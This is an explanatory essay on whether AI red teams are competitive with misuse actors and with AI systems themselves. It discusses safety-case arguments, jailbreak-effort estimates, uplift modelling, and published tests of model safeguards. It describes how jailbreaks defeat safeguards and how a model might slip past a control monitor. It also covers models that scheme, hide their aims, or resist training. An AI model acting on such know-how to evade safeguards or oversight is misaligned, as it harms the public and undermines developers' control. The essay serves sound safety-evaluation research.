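# Whether red teams can match users and AI systems at finding ways to cause unacceptable outcomes

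## The assumption and why safety arguments need it

A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that looks for ways to make a system cause harm so that someone can fix or assess them before real attackers find them. AI developers commonly have a red team test a new model before release. If the team finds no serious failure (a *null result*), the developer can cite that as evidence that the model is safe to release. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the team was about as good at finding failures as the people who will later try to misuse the model, and as the model itself in cases where the model might be the source of the harm.

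Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, is a small example of such preparation falling short. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but within 16 hours of the launch hostile users had drawn racist and sexually charged tweets out of Tay, the tweets had gone to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft had taken the chatbot down (Google DeepMind, 2022). The company said it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Its preparation may have worked against every abuse it had anticipated, but the users tried something else.

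The harms at issue have grown since then. Developers now worry about models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. To stop capable models from giving that help, they train them to refuse, run classifiers over inputs and outputs, and ban accounts. These measures are called *safeguards*, and a *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two breaks are easy to interpret, but it is much less clear whether the other two models would withstand a better-funded attacker. Breaking two models'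 safeguards is some evidence that the testers were competent, but success against weak targets doesn't show how often they would find a flaw in a strong one.

### Where the assumption enters the argument

A developer who wants to justify a release with results like these needs to build an argument around them. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a British defence standard's definition of a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described what one might look like for advanced AI and introduced the phrase "sufficiently competitive". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites their paper for the term and notes, as one drawback of red-teaming, that red teams sometimes fail to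 identify vulnerabilities.

The simplest argument that Clymer and colleagues describe is the *inability argument*. Its conclusion is that the AI systems cannot cause an unacceptable outcome (a harm that the developer or regulator has said must not happen) in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. It has six parts:

1. A red team has identified strategies that users or the AI systems could pursue to cause unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted the systems.
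2. The team has designed *proxy tasks*, safe test tasks chosen so that a system which fails them could not carry out the dangerous strategies either.
3. The systems fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have.
5. The systems will go on failing for as long as they are in use, even as they learn or people modify them.
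6. When it comes to identifying strategies that lead to such outcomes, the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with the users and with the AI systems themselves.

(The paper's numbering starts at the proxy tasks, so the competitiveness claim appears there as "subclaim 5".)

In one of the paper's examples, the unacceptable outcome is that AI systems acquire destructive power on their own. One strategy is to survive and replicate on the internet, at a profit, until they have amassed significant money. Nobody wants to test that directly, so the proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A system that fails this task presumably couldn't carry out the full strategy.

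Failure on the proxy task might only mean that the testers prompted the system badly or that it was holding back. So the red teamers do the task themselves, train the system on their demonstrations and test it again. Clymer and colleagues called this the gold standard at the time, but said it could mislead if the system can do the task in a way the demonstrations don't show, the training run goes wrong, there is too little data, or a sufficiently advanced system resists the training. Claim 5 deals with changes over time. In their example, a system that keeps learning in use could pick up missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

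All of this effort covers only the strategies listed at the start. If a strategy is missing from the list, it has no proxy task, so nobody fine-tunes for it or watches for it, and the test results are the same as if it didn't exist. Only the competitiveness claim connects the list to what people and systems will actually try, so the conclusion could be false even if the other five claims are true.

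Clymer and colleagues wrote that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so they settled for comparing red teams with the adversaries rather than requiring a complete list. This standard is lower than completeness but awkward to apply, because whether a team meets it depends on other people. The developer has to work out who the *misuse actors* (the people or groups who would use the system to cause harm) might be, what resources they have, and how badly they want a catastrophe.

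The difficulty the paper discusses most is scaffolding, the software and techniques that people build around a model to get more out of it. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, had already made models much more capable, and a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task. Clymer and colleagues propose two responses. A developer can demonstrate a *margin of safety*, for instance by showing that the system fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task, so that better scaffolding would be unlikely to enable it to do the real one. Or the developer can monitor progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, which works only while the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secure.

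For weak systems, safety arguments can rely mostly on the wide margin between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. We can be confident that GPT-2, an early language model, will not cause a catastrophe even without a brilliant red team. It is so far from being able to do anything on a plausible list of dangerous actions that it is presumably also far from being able to do anything the list omits. This inference becomes weaker as systems improve. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong but poor at scaling, since a system that could automate half of cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

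At that point they expected developers to turn to *control arguments*, in which the developer accepts that a system might be dangerous if left alone but claims that restrictions, such as isolation or a second model that monitors its outputs, prevent unacceptable outcomes. The paper repeats the competitiveness claim word for word for these arguments, but the red team's task is now to find ways around the restrictions. An oversight is more serious here than in an inability argument, where the system may be too weak to carry out a strategy that the team missed. A control argument doesn't rely on that weakness, so one missed way around the monitor may be all that an attacker needs. The paper grants that the red team has some advantages, such as private knowledge of the countermeasures, but doubts that a developer could still justify the claim for systems with superhuman outputs.

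Arguments that a model is well behaved also depend on how red teams compare with users. Clymer and colleagues call these trustworthiness arguments, and say they can fail if evaluators put less effort into finding jailbreaks than users collectively do after release. The paper classes this as "distribution shift", a systematic difference between testing and use, but it is the same competitiveness problem. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that searching for bad behaviour probably won't settle whether a model is *scheming*, meaning that it hides its real aims from its developer.

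### Missing a strategy and botching one

Clymer and colleagues state the claim as one about *identifying* strategies, but explain it as one about "identifying and executing" them. A red team can have one of these skills without the other.

Tay looks like a failure to identify a strategy. Google DeepMind says that so many inputs can make a model behave badly that it is hard to find them all before release. It adds that paying people to search is effective but expensive, which limits the number and variety of failures they find. A team can also identify the right strategy but execute it poorly. It might give up after a day on an approach that would have worked after a week, or build clumsy scaffolding, and then record that the approach does not work. This may be worse for the safety case than missing the strategy entirely, because the strategy is now listed as ruled out.

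More testers from more backgrounds should help with ideas, but execution takes skill, time and computing power. In an inability argument, fine-tuning covers part of the execution by training the system to do the proxy task as well as it can, but it doesn't help a tester who has to get something past a live monitor.

AISI adds that trusting a search that found nothing requires positive arguments that the search was reliable, such as that the red team was "well-incentivised and sufficiently capable". Incentives matter because a skilled team that would rather not delay its employer's launch could find nothing, just as an unskilled team could.

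### What a null result shows, in numbers

In his 2016 essay "Red teams", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an early case that if a team looks for inputs on which a system would fail catastrophically and finds none, this gives some confidence in the system. The amount of confidence can be calculated.

Let p be the probability, before testing, that a serious strategy exists, and let r be the probability that the team would find it if it does. Suppose for simplicity that the team never raises a false alarm. A null result can then come about because no strategy exists, which has probability 1 − p, or because one exists and the team missed it, which has probability p(1 − r). These add up to 1 − pr, so the probability that a strategy exists despite the null result is

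p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If p = 0.5, a serious strategy exists in 500 of every 1,000 systems. A team with r = 0.9 catches 450 of these and misses 50, so 50 of its 550 clean reports (9%) are wrong. A team with r = 0.5 is wrong in 33% of its clean reports. A team with r = 0.2 catches only 100, so 400 of its 900 clean reports (44%) are wrong, which is hardly better than the 50% it started from, even though its reports could read identically to those of the other two teams.

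Since r covers both thinking of the strategy and carrying it out, it can be lower than it seems. A team that would think of the strategy 80% of the time, and then make it work in 60% of those cases, has an r of 0.48. The result also depends on p, the starting probability that such a strategy exists. At p = 0.9, even if a team with r = 0.9 finds nothing, there is still a 47% chance that one exists.

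Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, derives a more general version. A null result multiplies the odds that a strategy exists (the probability that one exists divided by the probability that none does) by 1 − r. If the team also flags acceptable systems, with probability f, the factor becomes (1 − r)/(1 − f). When r and f are both 0.9, a null result provides no evidence, because the team was equally likely to find nothing whether or not a strategy existed.

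The same preprint gives a rule for how strong the evidence should be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs evidence that lowers those odds by a factor of 100. If there are no false alarms, that takes one campaign with r = 0.99 or two independent campaigns with r = 0.9 each. Kaur counts two campaigns as independent only if the second starts from scratch with different operators, so a hundred probes by one expert, each building on the one before, count as a single trial.

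A laboratory could estimate r by having its team test a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often the procedure succeeds on them. The preprint gives no tally for this claim, but the claim is at least believable, because only one result in its preliminary review of nine public disclosures had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. A reader who doesn't know r can't tell a 9% report from a 44% one.

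Attackers have not come into the calculation yet. A strategy that nobody finds hurts nobody, so the next step is to multiply by a further number, a: the chance that attackers find a strategy that the team missed. (They also have to carry it through, which the table below takes for granted.) With p = 0.5:

| Team's chance of finding the strategy (r) | Strategy exists after a null result | Attackers find it too, if a = 10% | if a = 50% | if a = 90% |
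| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 4% | 22% | 40% |

A poor team (r = 0.2) leaves a risk of 4% if attackers would find a tenth of what it missed, while an excellent team (r = 0.9) leaves 8% if attackers would find nine-tenths of what it missed. This is why Clymer and colleagues could ask for a competitive team rather than a perfect one, which can make the developer's task much easier. The regulator who demanded r = 0.99 could accept r = 0.9 if a is no more than about 11%.

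But a is also the number most open to dispute. A developer can estimate r, at least roughly, on models with known flaws, whereas a depends on strategies that the team did not think of or could not get to work, on people it has never met, and on the whole period the model stays in use. Whatever survived a good search is presumably hard to find, and many misuse actors are less skilled than professional testers, so a might be low. However, attackers may be far more numerous, have far more time, and think differently from the people a developer hires. Attackers who use much the same methods as the red team will tend to miss the same things, but if their methods differ, a high r is weak evidence that a is low. A developer who calls its red team competitive is claiming that a is small, and the null result can't support that claim because it would have been the same whether a was 10% or 90%.

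## Who the red team is compared with, and on what terms

Whether a red team counts as competitive depends on the adversary it is compared with. FAR.AI's testers were presumably much better at breaking safeguards than a lone amateur and much worse than an intelligence service. Their failure against two of the four models is therefore fairly good evidence that amateurs would fail too, but only weak evidence about intelligence services.

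*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument around one adversary, the *novice*, who has little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. (Clymer also led the 2024 paper that introduced "sufficiently competitive".) An effort counts as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A novice could probably afford one of FAR.AI's successful attacks, which cost under $300, many times over, but might not know how to carry it out.

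The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) offers a usable profile of a skilled criminal group. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations by the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one target and already own major attack infrastructure. The profile fits only roughly here because the Code uses it for people who might steal a model, not for people who misuse one through its ordinary interface. The Code's glossary has no matching entry for a state service.

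The novice and criminal columns below start from these definitions. Everything else in the table is rough judgement.

| | Lone novice | Skilled criminal group | State service | All users together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Little or none | Professional | Professional, in many fields | Mostly low, but the best may equal any tester |
| Time | Weeks to months | Several months | Years | As long as the model is available |
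| Money | Under $30,000 | Up to about €1 million | Far more | Little each, a great deal in total |
| Numbers | 1 | About 10 | Hundreds, if it matters enough | Possibly millions |
| Access | The public product | The public product, through many accounts | The same, and perhaps stolen weights | The public product |
| Persistence | Often gives up | High while it might pay | High | Individuals stop, others start |
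| Willingness to break the law | High, with limited means | High | High, especially abroad | Mostly low, but a few are enough |

A developer can plausibly hire people who beat the novice on every row except the last. The criminal group is already expensive to match. Ten people working 20 days a month for three months put in 600 person-days. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. At that minimum, a team of five has 100 person-days and spends some of them building and debugging the tests. No budget will match the numbers in the final column.

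A developer doesn't necessarily have to match the strongest adversary on the list. A state weapons programme may need a chatbot's help less than anyone, so the people best able to get past the safeguards may also gain least from doing so. The 2025 safety case relies on a similar idea, claiming separately that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular pathway. The evidence for that claim is experts' reading of capability tests. If the experts are wrong, perhaps because the model can stand in for the one specialist that a competent gang lacks, comparing the red team with novices doesn't cover the gang.

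### The team's advantages and handicaps

A red team that works with the developer has several advantages over most attackers. It can know how the defences work, whereas outsiders have to infer this from refusals, though they can learn more by probing and by reading the developer's published descriptions of its safeguards. The team may also get a version of the model without safeguards, or a view of its internal workings. Outsiders can't get either unless the weights leak or the developer releases them. AI assistance is a weaker advantage, because the developer may have a stronger unreleased model to help with the search, but attackers can use everything already on the market.

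Testers can also fail as often as they like, while a real user who keeps sending suspicious requests loses the account. In the 2025 design by Clymer and colleagues, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their record, but lets them continue. Repeated bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results noisier. A separate red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks a banned user would face when opening a new account.

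All of this makes an hour of testing more productive than an hour of attacking, so a null result from a well-supported team is stronger evidence than its hours of testing alone would suggest.

Money can fix some of these handicaps more easily than others. A developer can use pay to motivate the red team, and can give it more time by delaying the release or keeping the team at work afterwards. The team's small size is harder to make up for. A bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report, brings in more people, but they will still be a tiny fraction of the eventual users.

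Red teams cannot legally test some attacks, because a developer can authorise attacks on its own systems but not crimes against third parties. In the 2025 design, experts adjust the estimated cost of a ban to allow for illegal ways around it, so this part of the argument depends on their judgement rather than on testing.

Spending more before release cannot give a red team a technique that nobody has invented yet. The developer can only keep searching after release and, if it still controls the weights, patch the safeguards or restrict access when a new technique appears.

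### Better than the average novice

The competitiveness assumption reappears in the 2025 safety case as claim C2.2.1.4, which states that individual red teamers are "more competent on average than individual novice misuse actors", competitively resourced and well incentivized. This is much more definite than the 2024 wording because it specifies the adversary and separates skill from resources and motive. The claim compares individuals with individuals because the rest of the argument uses each tester's hours to estimate one attacker's effort.

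The hypothetical developer supports the claim with facts about how it set up the team:

- It hires contractors for their credentials in evading safeguards.
- It pays them large sums for success, under rules that match the threat (setting off the monitoring counts against them, for example).
- They have no equity in the company or other reason to want the model released.
- They have at least the resources and information that a novice would have.
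- The developer doesn't train the model on their attacks, except through the routine patching that users will also face. Otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping these particular people and nobody else.

Appendix D of the paper describes how to assemble such a team. The team has two pools of testers, hired contractors and participants in a public bounty programme, partly because a more varied group will explore more strategies. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and bounty participants earn money only when they get a harmful request answered. Clymer and colleagues worry about boredom and conflicts of interest, so the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others.

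The testers can rephrase a request, split it up, make the requests in any order and assemble an answer from many conversations. They can also submit an answer, see its score and try again. A real novice would have to get the steps in a useful order and wouldn't have a grader, so these rules favour the testers, which is safer than underestimating what a novice could do. The testers may also use anything a novice could use, including other AI models, social media, paid online workers and black markets. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the testers should have it too, or they will be at a disadvantage to the public.

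This specification is sensible, but two parts of it conflict. Dropping low scorers keeps testers working, but a tester who scores badly for a month may be the one trying something unusual, and the appendix calls for variety for that reason. The developer's list also includes no direct comparison of testers with novices. This omission may not matter much, because a contractor with professional credentials very likely outperforms someone with no experience. A missing comparison would matter for the criminal group, whose members also have credentials.

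### When one attacker can tell the rest

Even if C2.2.1.4 is true, a problem remains, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak can post it for others to use. Suppose each of ten testers has a 5% chance of finding a certain jailbreak, and each of 1,000 novices has only a 1% chance. If they all search independently, the team has a 40% chance of finding the jailbreak, while at least one novice is almost certain to find it. Real novices would try many of the same things, so their actual chance would be lower.

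The worst thing to share would be a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues point out that the person who finds it needn't be a misuse actor, since many people look for jailbreaks and publish them with no plan to hurt anybody. The red team should therefore be compared with whichever user is best at finding jailbreaks, whatever that person's intentions.

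Their red team keeps working while the model is in use, rather than trying to win that comparison before release. It searches the internet for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them. When the evidence indicates that risk will pass the developer's threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. The authors say a month would be too slow if such a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

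So beating the average novice can be enough, but only for harms that take a long time to prepare, and only if the developer learns of the jailbreak soon after the attackers do. The argument therefore depends largely on the developer's speed rather than the team's skill. The second condition would fail if a closed group shared a jailbreak without selling it.

### What official guidance asks for

The EU Code makes part of this a commitment. Under Appendix 3.2, companies that sign agree to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". *Elicitation* means getting as much as possible out of a model through prompting, tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Signatories therefore commit to matching misuse actors at carrying out a strategy, but the Code has no equivalent standard for thinking of one. The closest it comes is requiring open-ended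 testing for unexpected behaviours. Appendix 3.3 commits companies to "at least state-of-the-art techniques" when they test their safeguards, but does not require them to match any adversary.

The text also says that evaluators should have a doctorate, three years of relevant work or similar experience. They should get adequate computing power, staff and time, for example "at least 20 business days" for most systemic risks, and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, companies must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, which partly offsets the deadline.

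The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on its list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The AI Office, which oversees the Code, will review it at least every two years, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

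*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent. The institute calls it "valuable" to add which threat actors they have in mind. It also recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence, and that developers retest regularly, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were good enough at launch. Many of the recommendations in Appendix D come from the full version of these principles.

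In the United States, the relevant guidance on misuse risk is NIST AI 800-1, from the national standards agency. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties organisation, commented on a draft and asked for stronger advice on red-teaming. It wanted developers to include subject-matter experts, teach testers the common ways around safeguards and let them work in realistic conditions. Earlier that year IAPS (2024), a think tank, had asked NIST to recommend "adversary simulation", in which testers imitate well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated attackers. That would have been closer to a parity standard than CDT's list because it covers persistence, and a tester who knows every common method can still stop after two days. Both requests came from outside NIST, so they don't show what it adopted.

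### What outsiders can check

Critics object that none of this helps the public if developers don't report who did the testing, for how long and with what access. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* complained that companies were inconsistent in providing model cards (the reports that accompany a release, also called system cards), and that many omitted safety evaluations. Similarly, Kaur's review of public disclosures found almost no exact harm rates.

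The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with Appendix 3.2 of the Code. It recorded some useful practices, including flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cyber tests, and results based on giving a model five attempts at a question about weapons. Those details help a reader judge how hard the developer pushed the model, but they are much less useful for judging the testers. To tell whether a team could match a criminal group, a reader needs to know how many testers there were, their backgrounds, how many hours they worked and how they were paid. The comparison covers models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show whether system cards from 2026 are better.

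Signing the Code won't necessarily make this information public. Signatories must tell the AI Office what access and other resources their internal and external evaluators had. But they need to publish only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore be able to judge whether a red team was competitive when the public can't.

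### Leaving a margin instead

A developer that can't show parity can try to show that parity isn't needed, because the margin of safety is so wide that a better team wouldn't have changed the conclusion. In the 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin on a continuous scale, using components and easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can manage and the real task.

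Suppose the dangerous task would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the red team can get the model to do tasks of up to one hour. The developer doesn't know how good the attackers' scaffolding will be, but thinks it very unlikely to let the model do tasks more than five times as long. Five hours is still far short of 40, so the developer can concede that attackers are better at scaffolding and still conclude that they are very unlikely to get the model to do the dangerous task. If the red team can already get the model to do ten-hour tasks, the same fivefold allowance gives 50 hours and the argument fails.

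The EU Code requires a margin too. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. It must also take into account how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, so a poor record could count against a developer. The developer must tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold.

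A margin compensates better for clumsy execution than for missed strategies. The 40 hours in the example apply only to a strategy that the team thought of. If another route to the same harm takes eight hours, the one-hour model is much closer to being dangerous than the developer believes, and the ten-hour model is already dangerous.

This remedy also stops working as models improve. The 2025 safety case starts after capability tests have shown that the model would give meaningful help without its safeguards, and it accepts that the developer can then no longer make an inability argument. The developer can only leave a margin in its estimate of how long the safeguards would hold. If testers needed 200 hours to get past them and the developer cautiously assumes that attackers would need 50, the margin covers attackers who search four times as fast as the testers, but not someone who copies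 a working jailbreak from a forum in ten minutes.

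## Turning red-team hours into an estimate of attackers' effort

If testers need 200 hours to get past a model's safeguards, a developer still doesn't know how many attackers would give up before then, or how much harm the rest would do. In their 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues described a way to estimate both by combining a test of how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards with a model of how attackers respond to that difficulty.

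### From harmful requests to effort curves

The procedure starts with experts on the threat writing a list of harmful requests that covers every stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions in which a real attacker would ask. The people who build the safeguards don't see the list, since they might otherwise tune the safeguards to it. If any requests are too dangerous to show even to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but has to justify doing so, for instance by showing that it trained the model to refuse the milder ones just as thoroughly.

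A representative list of tasks is hard to write when many routes lead to the same harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy, or unusually close to innocent work, so that someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the others. This depends on the experts knowing what the other tasks involve.

Each tester then tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards) and plots a curve for each tester, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. A curve that rises steadily suggests the tester is getting past the safeguards one request at a time. One that stays flat for 60 hours and then rises sharply suggests the tester has found a universal jailbreak.

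Besides adding time for account bans, the developer has to correct these raw curves for patching, which works differently in a test. In the example, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours using the jailbreaks it has learned of. A tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before the next update, whereas a real attacker also has to work on the rest of a project and can use only a few answers a day. So the developer patches the test version every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first, because its experts think a novice could use at most three answers a day. If testers find jailbreaks too rarely to test patching properly, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different testers.

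Finally, the developer combines the curves and extrapolates from them to estimate how long it would take to get any given number of requests answered. The extrapolation matters most for a developer that tests only occasionally, because it has to cover whatever happens between tests.

### How long attackers will keep going

The second part of the procedure, which Clymer and colleagues call the *uplift model*, estimates how much harm the AI adds to what would have happened anyway. It needs two inputs that no red team can supply. The *time-cost curve* gives an attacker's chance of success after a given time working on the project. The *willingness-to-pay distribution* describes how long attackers will work before quitting. Threat experts estimate both, using capability tests to judge how much the AI would speed up the work.

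Let N be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, S(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers will spend. (The paper uses different letters.) The expected damage per year is

risk = N × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this once for a world without the AI and once for a world with the protected AI. The difference is the uplift, and the developer wants to show that it stays below some threshold.

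The red team's results enter through S(t). Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a week, and getting k requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(k) weeks in total. Then

S_protected(k/Q + E(k)) = S_unprotected(k/Q).

In words, the attacker gets the same help and reaches the same chance of success, but later. E(k) comes from the testers' curves, so the calculation assumes that attackers work as fast as testers. Claim C2.2.1.4, that testers are more competent on average than novices, is meant to ensure that any error overstates the risk.

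The model rests on six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although a helpful AI might tempt people who would never otherwise have tried. Another is that the AI affects the risk only by changing how long the work takes. The paper describes the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but still considers it better than no model. It also warns that combining many cautious assumptions could burden companies with false alarms.

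### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 would-be attackers, and for simplicity anyone who puts in the required time succeeds. Without the AI, the project takes 40 weeks, and 5 of the 100 would spend that long. With an unprotected AI, it takes 10 weeks, and 40 would spend that long. The red team reports that the safeguards add 20 weeks, bringing the total to 30 weeks, which only 10 attackers would spend. By the red team's estimate, the safeguards cut the number of attackers who succeed only because of the AI from 35 to 5.

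Now suppose that the test data are the same, but real attackers get past the safeguards three times as fast as the testers did. The safeguards then add about 7 weeks instead of 20, and the project takes about 17 weeks. In this example the number of willing attackers halves with every ten extra weeks, so roughly 25 go ahead. That is 20 more than without the AI, rather than the 5 more the developer expected.

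| Attackers' speed compared with testers' | Weeks added by safeguards | Total weeks | Attackers who go ahead | More than without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 20 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.4 times | 14 | 24 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 times | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 times | 7 | 17 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 times | 2 | 12 | 35 | 30 |

So a threefold error in estimating attackers' speed becomes a fourfold error in estimating uplift. A developer that set its threshold at 10 additional attackers and expected 5 would think it had a comfortable margin, but the number would reach 10 if attackers were only 1.4 times as fast as the testers.

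Overestimating the attackers' speed does much less damage. If attackers were half as fast as the testers, the safeguards would add 40 weeks and the project would take 50 weeks with the AI. It would take only 40 weeks without the AI, so attackers would do better to ignore it and the uplift would be zero. The developer would have overestimated the uplift by 5 attackers, whereas underestimating the attackers' speed can lead it to underestimate the uplift by up to 30.

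How much the red team's competence matters depends on how much effort different attackers are willing to make. If every attacker were willing to spend two years, the safeguards would deter nobody and the team's competence would make no difference. It matters most when many attackers are close to giving up, and surveys of experts seem an unreliable way to find out whether they are.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

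Few developers publish anything like E(k). The closest thing to a public series comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which uses a simpler measure of how long its expert testers need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. The testers needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known attack. The second took them over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new attack. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined.

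Seven hours of expert time is hard to reconcile with the 20 weeks in the invented example. Someone who finds one universal jailbreak and keeps using it adds less than a day to a 10-week project. The delay becomes serious only if the developer keeps blocking the jailbreaks. If it blocked each one within a day, and every replacement took another 7 hours, then 50 working days would take 350 hours of work, or about nine weeks full-time. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the new one, though copying a published one could be quick. The time to a first universal jailbreak is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting whether an attacker will give up.

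Even as a comparison, the time taken to break a model varies a lot with what the testers ask for. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies ranged from around 30 minutes to 5 hours. He called the time taken "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

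In 2026, the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. This test was about cyberattacks and the earlier pair was about biology, so the six hours shouldn't be read as a decline from seven.

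Counting people's hours also leaves out the work that machines do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the company used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. An expert can set up such a search and leave it running, which adds few hours to the human total.

### Stronger safeguards or a weaker team

The number of hours a red team needs goes up when safeguards improve, but it also goes up when the team gets worse, for example because its best people have left or those who remain are bored. A developer that reports only the hours can't tell which happened, and has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that its safeguards improved.

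The UK government described the institute's result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Davies said the institute's testers came up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so they are unlikely to have become worse. If they improved between the two tests, a 40-fold rise understates how much harder the second model was to break.

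However, the red team spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, and the 7 hours inventing a new one. If nobody had published the first attack, the same people might have needed much longer to break the older model. A model that falls to a public attack is still easy for attackers to break, but this difference makes the ratio a poor measure of how much the underlying defences improved. The ratio is also based on only two models.

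One remedy is to have the current team try to break the older model again. Suppose the older model originally took 10 minutes to break and the newer one takes 7 hours, about 40 times as long. If the team still breaks the older model in 10 minutes, its speed hasn't changed and the safeguards account for the whole increase. If the older model now takes an hour, the team has become six times slower and the safeguards account for only a sevenfold increase. If it takes 2 minutes, the team has become five times faster and the safeguards account for an increase of about 200-fold. The developer needs to keep a copy of the old model and its safeguards to run this test. Testers who remember how they broke the old model will look faster than they are, so some of the testers should be new to it.

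The comparison is cleaner when the attacks stay fixed. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full account of FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 to 0 among the attacks an expert had put together. In the other four areas tested, it stayed about the same or rose. Because the attacks were identical, these results can't be due to a change in testers. But a model can become resistant to every attack in a fixed set and remain weak against new ones, which a live team would at least look for.

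### What FAR.AI's dollar figures measure

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures attackers' effort in money. The tests, run in June and July 2026, included 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The attacks used techniques from a set of 67, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so Timm and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 combinations and had one experienced red-teamer choose another 500.

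To save money, they tried each attack on 8 requests per area first. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

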